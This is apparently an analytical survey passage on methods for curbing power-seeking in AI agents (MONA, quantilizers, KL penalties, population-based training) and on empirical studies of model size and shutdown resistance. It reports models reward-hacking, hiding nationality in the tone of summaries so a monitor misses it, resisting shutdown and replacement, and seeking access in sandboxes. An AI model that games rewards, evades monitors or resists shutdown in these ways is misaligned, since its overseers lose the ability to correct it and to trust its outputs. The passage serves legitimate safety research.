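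Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often. Their design is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently capable goal-directed agent would benefit from power over the outside world. But the room matters as much as the short horizon, because an agent that sends email or controls a robot affects the world while its rewards are still coming in.

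### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for agents outside a box. They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that only pay off together and that its designers would reject if they understood them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", instead trains each action to maximize

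immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what actually happens next.

Farquhar and colleagues use the criterion of Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step, but it has no reason to act now to make later deception easier.

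The researchers tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. When the task was to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

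The second environment involved loan applications. The agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Each rewarded decision earned +1 and any other decision earned −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent did better by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality detected almost nothing.

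The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment does show that the hidden signal depended on giving the summary credit for the later decision.

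The third environment was a 4-by-4 grid in which the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. An agent trained to look one step ahead, with approval based on the intended behaviour, pushed in one box. Agents trained with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without cheating.

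### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the best reward obtainable from the next state onwards, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. With such approval, MONA is one-step search with accurate values. In the four-outcome world, this would bring the share of reward functions for which the agent avoids "off" back to 3/4. But if the overseer gives "off" any approval above 1 and gives s1 none, the agent always chooses "off", since no reward is below −1. A modest amount of approval for stopping is enough because the agent gives no weight to later rewards.

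However, approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as approval. The MONA agent then learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries too. An overseer who relies on a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without explaining why.

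MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the agent could still write a program that recognizes the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the grid experiment, adds that a short-sighted agent can also stumble on a hack that earns reward immediately. It also notes that approval without short-sighted training gives an agent reason to influence the overseer over many steps.

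How much a short horizon restricts an agent therefore depends largely on the size of a step. An overseer can probably judge a step that is a single web request, but if each step can be a program of 10,000 lines, a short horizon restricts very little. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm with it, and admit that this may be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman system.

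A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, and a shorter one doesn't always reduce hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small world in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack by luck and then find the rest. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right. They also accept that a model might pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, so removing the incentive to hack doesn't guarantee that the model won't be inclined to do so.

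MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which they expected developers to be able to spot and correct most reward hacking.

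### Long-term incentives from the outer loop

An agent designed to be short-sighted can still end up acting for the long term because of how developers select among agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* when the learning process would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. With a short horizon, long-term incentives are still present but not revealed.

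Their test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. A learner with a discount factor of 0 ignores the next reward, so it should defect, and a simple learner did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and uses an outer loop to regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, but large populations often learned to cooperate, because learners that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied. This happened even when the outer loop compared scores after every step, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment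 ago and is receiving the benefit.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, despite a discount factor of 0. While the algorithm is mostly defecting, its estimate for defecting falls, because its previous move was usually a defection too. It then switches to cooperating and rarely tries defecting again.

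Suppose a company has 50 delivery robots that each maximize tonight's deliveries. A robot that hides from the technician for an hour makes one fewer delivery tonight but 7 more tomorrow, so no robot has a reason to hide. But if the company copies the software of its best performers to the rest of the fleet every month, hiding will spread, because any robot that hides by accident will make more deliveries overall. Scientist AI's rule against choosing checkpoints by their results in deployment is meant to prevent this kind of selection.

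Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's investments go to another. This brought cooperation close to the original level in most of their tests, although it stayed as high as 20 per cent in some runs with small populations. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further. In that simulation, learners with the outer loop shifted users more than those without it only when their accuracy was above about 60 per cent, which suggests that weak systems may show few signs of a problem that appears in stronger ones.

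### Settling for good enough

Weaker optimization makes the agent search less hard for the best action without changing its planning horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of Google DeepMind's plans, explains that this could help because exploiting a flawed goal may take more optimization than finding the behaviour the designers wanted.

The oldest form of weaker optimization is the *satisficer*, which takes the first action that scores above some threshold. Its safety depends on which other actions also score above it. For the delivery company's planning program, better routes gave 400 deliveries over 100 evenings, persuasive status messages gave 580, and the update that blocks the shutdown signal gave 1,000. The messages and the update both interfere with shutdown. With a threshold of 350, all three options qualify, so a satisficer that picks among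 them at random interferes with shutdown two times out of three. With a threshold of 500, it does so every time.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed *quantilizers* as an alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is one way to get a good enough result, whereas a quantilizer need not. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary actions, such as those a human employee might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

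This gives a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the utility function. Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the true cost of each action, which the designers may not know but which is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

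expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution)/q

If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 times, even if the flawed utility function ranks every disastrous action at the top.

The limit applies to each choice separately, so the allowed increase in risk multiplies over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster needs two independent steps, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. Quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.01 keeps the risk of disaster at or below 1 in 10,000. Quantilizing each step separately could raise the probability of each step to 1 in 10, and the risk of disaster to 1 in 100. Quantilizing each choice therefore gives very little protection when an agent makes thousands of separate choices a day.

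### Why a quantilizer can still seek power

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers and some quantilizers, because rearranging their utilities can move their choice from one set of outcomes to another. The four-outcome world shows how this can be true alongside the limit just derived, although the two seem to conflict.

Suppose the base distribution picks one of the eight deterministic policies at random. Four of them end at "off", two at B, and one each at C and D. The quantilizer avoids "off" with the following probabilities, averaged over reward functions.

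| q | Average probability of avoiding "off" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/8 or less | 3/4 |

Below q = 1/8, the quantilizer picks the best outcome, like a full optimizer. Its probability of avoiding shutdown is still limited to 1/q times that of the base distribution. But the base distribution already avoids shutdown half the time, so the limit is above 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

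Now suppose the base distribution comes from couriers who stop when asked 999 times out of 1,000, with the remaining 0.001 split equally among B, C and D. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer avoids "off" at most 10 per cent of the time for any reward function, and 5 per cent on average. Rearranging the rewards can't make avoidance more likely than shutdown, so the procedure isn't retargetable away from shutdown. This is because its choice depends on the base distribution as well as on utilities, and the base distribution gives the outcomes very different probabilities. But if q falls to 1/3,000, the quantilizer can again choose the outcome with the highest reward, and it avoids "off" 3/4 of the time on average.

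A quantilizer is thus unlikely to resist shutdown if resisting is rare in its base distribution and q is much larger than that base probability. Choosing q involves guessing that probability. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to know which quantile to allow or which distribution to start from. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, also said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

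### Penalties for drifting from a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a related restriction. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving away from a *base policy* β, usually the model as it was before this training. They usually measure the change in nats with the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(π(a)/β(a)) over the actions a that the new policy π takes.

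A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it can take 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats is a much weaker safeguard, because it restricts only the average log-probability ratio, not the ratio for each action. A policy could stay within the limit while taking a one-in-a-million action 38 per cent of the time, as long as it otherwise behaved like the base policy. The quantilizer would take that action at most once in 10,000 times.

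*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness, which is that the base policy is normally only an imitation of people. Suppose couriers never hide from a technician. A careful imitator that meets a technician in an unfamiliar uniform can't rule out hiding, so it might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Switching to a policy of hiding then adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the divergence from the imitator, and adds little more afterwards, because the imitator now predicts that the hiding will continue. The divergence from the couriers themselves would be infinite. Quantilizers have the same problem. At q = 0.01, the robot could hide up to 10 per cent of the time.

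Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator that predicts using every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simple ones. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum expected reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the reward function and the event. More training data affects it only indirectly, by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and that difficulty grows extremely slowly.

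Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 10 nats it did so less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

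The experiment supports only part of the theory. The penalty failed to prevent silence, which is a simple behaviour. But the theorem requires the behaviour to be simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons, and it harmed nobody. The experiment also shows that designers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per word, since an agent can use up its allowed divergence on one early switch.

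Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy, a *pessimistic* imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrator. If three plausible models give hiding a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no finite budget lets the agent hide. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the real demonstrator. When the models disagree too much to allow any action, the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

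*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to *best-of-N*, a simpler method that generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N can make a bad answer at most N times as likely, so with N = 100 it has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the reward model may be accurate only for typical answers, and a larger N produces more unusual ones. The paper proposes lowering each answer's score according to how unusual the answer is. This would probably catch a string of gibberish that happens to score well, but would be less likely to catch a polite message about urgent parcels that persuades the technician to leave the robot on.

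## Do small models seek power less than large ones?

Developers often release a model in several sizes, so researchers can compare small and large networks without building new ones. Comparisons so far show no consistent effect of size on power-seeking. Larger networks are often better at exploiting flaws in their rewards, which is different from seeking power. Among language models, the prompt or the stage of training often matters more than size. Some models look safe only because they can't do the task or don't understand it.

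### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how reward hacking depends on an agent's *optimization power*, which they define as the effective search space of policies the agent has access to. Optimization power is close to the size of the agent's policy class, but it also depends on how thoroughly training searches that class. They varied it by changing the number of parameters, the precision of the agent's actions, the quality of its observations and the length of its training.

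The researchers built nine *proxy rewards*, convenient stand-ins for what the designers wanted, for simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it separately on the true reward. As they made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, because the agent switched to a different strategy.

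In one of these cases, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones keep the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose the 19 cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second if the agent's car stays on the ramp, and all 20 drive at 27 if it merges. The average speed is 27 with the merge and 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 without it, so the proxy favours keeping the car on the ramp.

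Limiting the agent's actions had a similar effect to shrinking its network. When Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to coarser values, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward was higher.

In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks did better on both measures. The agent flies a plane over a river, and one proxy rewarded it for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered more skilfully and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some agents, however, survived by exploiting a bug that held the plane motionless at the start of the level.

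None of this is evidence of power-seeking. A convergent incentive has to hold for many different goals, whereas parking on the ramp helps with average speed and very little else. Parking also doesn't keep the car's options open, since the car ends the simulation having gone nowhere. The plane stays alive because the proxy rewards survival itself, not because survival helps it get something else. The experiments do show that a larger network can find strategies that a smaller one misses. If avoiding shutdown were one of those strategies and earned more reward, the larger network would be more likely to learn it.

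### What language models say they want

In an early study of this question in language models, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write large sets of questions, then put them to models of different sizes. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

Such answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, and one answer may not even be good evidence of what the model would say if asked again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) reused part of this question set and asked the models each question at least 30 times. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its answers varied unusually widely.

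A model's errors have a consistent part (the square of the *bias*) and an inconsistent part (the *variance*). In the simplest case, a model should always accept disconnection but resists with probability p. Its mean squared error is p, made up of p² from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. Bias therefore accounts for 95 per cent of the error if the model resists 95 per cent of the time, as one would expect of an agent with a settled aim, while variance accounts for 95 per cent if it resists 5 per cent of the time. Inconsistent errors can still do harm, because a system that handles thousands of requests a day would resist many times a day.

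Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions and found that larger models made fewer errors. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. If a comparison uses only one answer per question, a difference due to chance can therefore look like a difference in disposition.

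### Two sizes of Qwen3

Two recent studies use InstrumentalEval, a test that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The tested model responds to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response shows such behaviour.

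In one scenario, an AI is organizing a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The AI is asked what it would do, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". This wording strongly encourages underhanded answers, so a high score may reflect the model's willingness to play along as much as any aim of its own.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the test on six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The base versions were trained only to predict text, the instruct versions were also trained to follow instructions, and the thinking versions were trained to reason at length before answering. Every prompt ended with one of two suffixes. The "pro" suffix was an instruction to prioritize finishing the objective and to keep control of the resources needed for it. The "anti"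 suffix was an instruction to be transparent and not to deceive, self-replicate or resist shutdown. The table gives the percentage of usable responses that the judge, GPT-5.2, classified as instrumental or as refusals on safety grounds.

| Model | Pro: instrumental | Pro: refused | Anti: instrumental | Anti: refused | Drop in instrumental responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91 | 0.00 | 23.53 | 0.00 | 42.38 |
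| 4B instruct | 71.83 | 11.27 | 4.23 | 5.63 | 67.60 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69 | 5.63 | 9.86 | 2.82 | 71.83 |
| 30B base | 60.00 | 0.00 | 25.35 | 2.82 | 34.65 |
| 30B instruct | 81.69 | 12.68 | 2.82 | 19.72 | 78.87 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24 | 9.86 | 4.23 | 21.13 | 69.01 |

Hoscilowicz reports that with the anti suffix, the larger instruct and thinking models had lower rates than the smaller ones. But for the instruct models, 4.23 per cent is 3 responses out of 71 and 2.82 per cent is 2 out of 71, so the whole difference is a single response. (The percentages fit 71 scenarios, not 76, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

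The thinking models differ by four responses, 7 against 3. If each of those ten responses had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With the pro suffix, the larger instruct model did worse than the smaller one (58 responses against 51), while the larger thinking model did better (52 against 58). Hoscilowicz sensibly advises readers not to treat differences of a few percentage points as a clear shift.

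The choice of suffix made a far bigger difference. For the larger instruct model, switching from the pro suffix to the anti suffix cut instrumental responses from 58 to 2. But the study had no neutral suffix, so it can't show how models of either size behave without a push in one direction.

With the anti suffix, the larger instruct model refused 14 times and the smaller one 4 times. The larger thinking model refused 15 times and the smaller one twice. Developers train models to refuse, so these differences may reflect post-training more than size.

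The base models are harder still to compare, because Hoscilowicz leaves out nonsensical responses. The smaller base model's 65.91 per cent is consistent only with 29 out of 44 counted responses, so a large part of its output was unusable. The unusable output reflects a lack of ability and doesn't show what the model would do if it could write a coherent plan.

It is unclear which of the two networks should count as smaller. Qwen3-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* network, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), while the 4-billion-parameter network uses all of its parameters. Qwen3-30B can therefore store more but does less computation per token. If limits on size and limits on computation affect learned search differently, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, a single parameter count can't measure both.

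### One model at different stages of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used all 76 scenarios to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. This is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers published versions from many points in its training. They first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

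GPT-4o judged the responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged those of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the last column shows how often the two judges agreed.

| Model and stage | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| 7B, after preference pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
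| 7B, reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 69.7% |
| 7B, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |
| 32B, after example answers | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | not given |
| 32B, final | 22.4% | 13.2–32.9% | not given |

Between step 200 and the final version, the number of instrumental responses from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 35 to 9, although its parameter count did not change. This fall during reinforcement learning followed a smaller rise. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little reason to gather resources or preserve itself. Penalties for drifting from an earlier version may also have limited the change. The researchers add that the model may still represent such plans but write them down less often.

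The overall fall from 25.0 to 11.8 per cent is reasonably well supported. Thirteen scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and three started to. The paper gives two different p-values for the same test, 0.015 in its abstract and 0.009 in its main text, but both are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The peak is much less certain. At step 200 the judges agreed on only 42 of the 76 responses, hardly more than if they had tossed coins. The responses also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. If later versions reasoned for longer, some may have scored lower only because they ran out of tokens before giving a plan.

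The 32-billion-parameter model gave more instrumental responses than the 7-billion-parameter model at both stages where Alparslan and colleagues tested it, 27 against 19 after the example answers and 17 against 9 at the end. The confidence intervals overlap, but both models faced the same scenarios, so one can compare them scenario by scenario. At the end, 13 scenarios produced an instrumental response only from the larger model and 5 only from the smaller one. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the larger model is more prone to instrumental responses.

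A careless choice of versions could make the small model seem either more or less power-seeking than the large one. At step 200, the small model has about twice the rate of the finished large model, but the finished small model has about half. Models of different sizes from different developers probably also differ in the amount and kind of training they received.

### Looking safe by mistake

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests how models act, whereas InstrumentalEval has them describe what they would do. The paper adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that a language model reads the grid as text and replies with up, down, left or right. The agent receives an *observed reward*, while a *hidden reward* measures what the designers wanted.

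In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal past a tile that may shut it down. It should neither avoid the tile nor disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41, about the highest possible, while GPT-5-mini earned −18. But the Qwen model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up. The model didn't know that the tile could shut it down, so we can't infer from its reward that it is willing to be shut down.

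Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in four environments, excluding the one with the shutdown tile. Before this training, all four sizes scored close to the minimum. None showed the gap between observed and hidden reward that is typical of reward hacking, because none could earn much of either, so someone who tested the models only at this stage might have called them all safe.

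After training, the gap between observed and hidden reward appeared at every size. One environment is a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single tile instead of completing laps. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

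In another environment, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalizes it. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of its three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. On these rounded figures the gap is 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower for the larger model. They had to stop the larger model's runs in these two environments before training had settled.

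They tried several fixes to the training process. Giving separate credit for each step made no difference, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. They think the models are competent enough to find the nearest source of reward immediately, so the models never try the safer route.

Size may have mattered in a third environment, where the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters headed straight for the water, which ended the episode. They apparently mistook it for the goal. Training then reinforced the mistake, because the agent loses a point with every step and so loses fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, though this didn't happen reliably.

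The smaller agents kept ending their own episodes because they had misread the map and the reward penalized longer episodes, so this behavior isn't evidence that small models accept shutdown more readily.

### Does resistance to shutdown grow with size?

The best-known test of shutdown resistance doesn't directly compare models by size. In the experiment, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

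The prompt also had a large effect. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. When researchers at Google DeepMind later explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. The models had instructions to finish the problems, so conflicting instructions may have caused much of the original resistance.

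Thorstad reads most of the results for the 12 models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for o3 and GPT-5, which could get round the script and stopped when told. For the less capable models, compliance could also mean that they didn't find a way round it. Capability also isn't the same as size, and OpenAI and xAI don't publish the sizes of these models.

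Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, offer a more direct comparison. They had 23 models play two roles in each of 1,000 scenarios. In the first role, the model is a deployed system and must advise whether a candidate that scores slightly better on standard tests should replace it. In the second, the model is the candidate, and the choice and test scores are unchanged. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model, in both roles, recommends the system it is playing.

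| Smaller model | Rate | Larger model | Rate | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | off for both |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | off for both |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | Qwen3-30B | 33.2% | on for both |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | gpt-oss-120b | 51.5% | on for both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | off for both |
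| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | on for Sonnet only |
| GPT-5 Nano | 28.5% | GPT-5 Mini | 46.2% | on for Mini only |

In all five pairs with matching reasoning settings, the larger model has the lower rate. This is the opposite of what Perez and colleagues found, but some of the gaps are small. The rate for Qwen3-30B with reasoning had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs, and the two gpt-oss models differ by less than the smaller one's standard deviation. The biggest gap is between two Llama releases, so post-training may explain some of it.

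Reasoning and prompting again affected the rate at least as much as model size did. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 44 percentage points, more than any difference between sizes in the table. Telling Qwen3-30B, with reasoning off, that it should accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. With reasoning on, telling it "This is an evaluation" lowered its rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come from detecting the test.

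Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, but in a version of the test with real models and their published scores, it often agreed to be replaced by models that scored worse, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. A high rate doesn't prove that a model wants to survive, because a model that argues for whatever role it is given would also score highly. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by adding a neutral role. Models gave mostly the same advice as the candidate as they did in the neutral role, so the inconsistency came mainly from their resisting replacement when they played the deployed system.

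Tests with real tools suggest the reverse pattern. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models control of a sandboxed Linux computer and a series of administration tasks. They looked for unnecessary attempts to gain access, gather resources, avoid termination or hide actions. After humans checked the flagged cases, the rates of such attempts ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent of tasks.

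Three developers had two models each in the test, and each time the smaller or faster model had the lower rate:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.6 per cent.
- GPT-5 mini had 0.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 had 1.5 per cent.
- Grok-4 Fast had 0 per cent and Grok-4 had 0.8 per cent.

These differences rest on only 40 cases among 2,800 tasks, and more than half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model often started later tasks on its own after guessing their requirements from their names, which Azarm and colleagues regard as hallucination more than strategy. Grok-4 Fast had clean results partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never opened the files that contained the tests. A model that gives up early finishes less of the work, but it also has fewer chances to seek power. Across all models, tasks that took 16 to 20 turns produced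 power-seeking about nine times as often as those that took five or fewer.

Models from the same family differed most clearly in how they responded to an order to stop. During the tasks, the models received a security alert, with the correct code, that told them to abandon their work. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.34 for resistance and GPT-5 mini 0.03, while Grok-4 averaged 0.30 and Grok-4 Fast 0. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages. The ability to suspect forged orders is useful, and a weaker model may lack it, but here it also led models to reject a genuine order. Azarm and colleagues count this resistance separately from power-seeking, and the models' stated reasons were about who had sent the order, not about continuing to run.

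### How to isolate the policy class

To show that the policy class itself makes a difference, an experiment would have to change the set of available policies and keep everything else the same. This is easiest in a small simulated world, such as a simple version of the delivery robot's office, where researchers can calculate the best policy for every goal. They could train networks of several sizes from scratch, with the same algorithm, observations, actions and goals, and measure three things for each size:

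1. To test *ability*, reward the network directly for avoiding shutdown. If it can't learn to do so even then, its compliance elsewhere reveals nothing about its incentives.
2. To measure *incentive*, calculate how much more reward the best policy that the network can represent earns by staying on than by shutting down.
3. To measure *disposition*, train the network on ordinary deliveries under many rearrangements of the goal, then count how often it avoids shutdown when it gets the chance.

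The four-outcome world gives exact predictions for such a test. An optimizer should avoid "off" for half of the reward functions if its network must take the same action everywhere, and for three-quarters if it can reach every outcome. If a small network passes the ability test for every outcome but still avoids "off" for far fewer than three-quarters of the reward functions, its size must affect what it learns, not only what it can reach. Researchers should also include goals for which staying on earns nothing extra. A network that still avoids shutdown under those goals is disposed to do so even without an incentive.

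With language models, researchers would have to vary the size of the whole network separately from the number of parameters that training adjusts. They could take networks of four sizes from one family, with the same pretraining, and train each further in four ways, adjusting 13 parameters, a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter or all the weights. All 16 combinations would have to use the same data for this further training, because narrow training on bad advice can cause broad misalignment even in small models. Each run should stop at the same score on the ordinary task, so that a model doesn't look safe merely because it has learned less.

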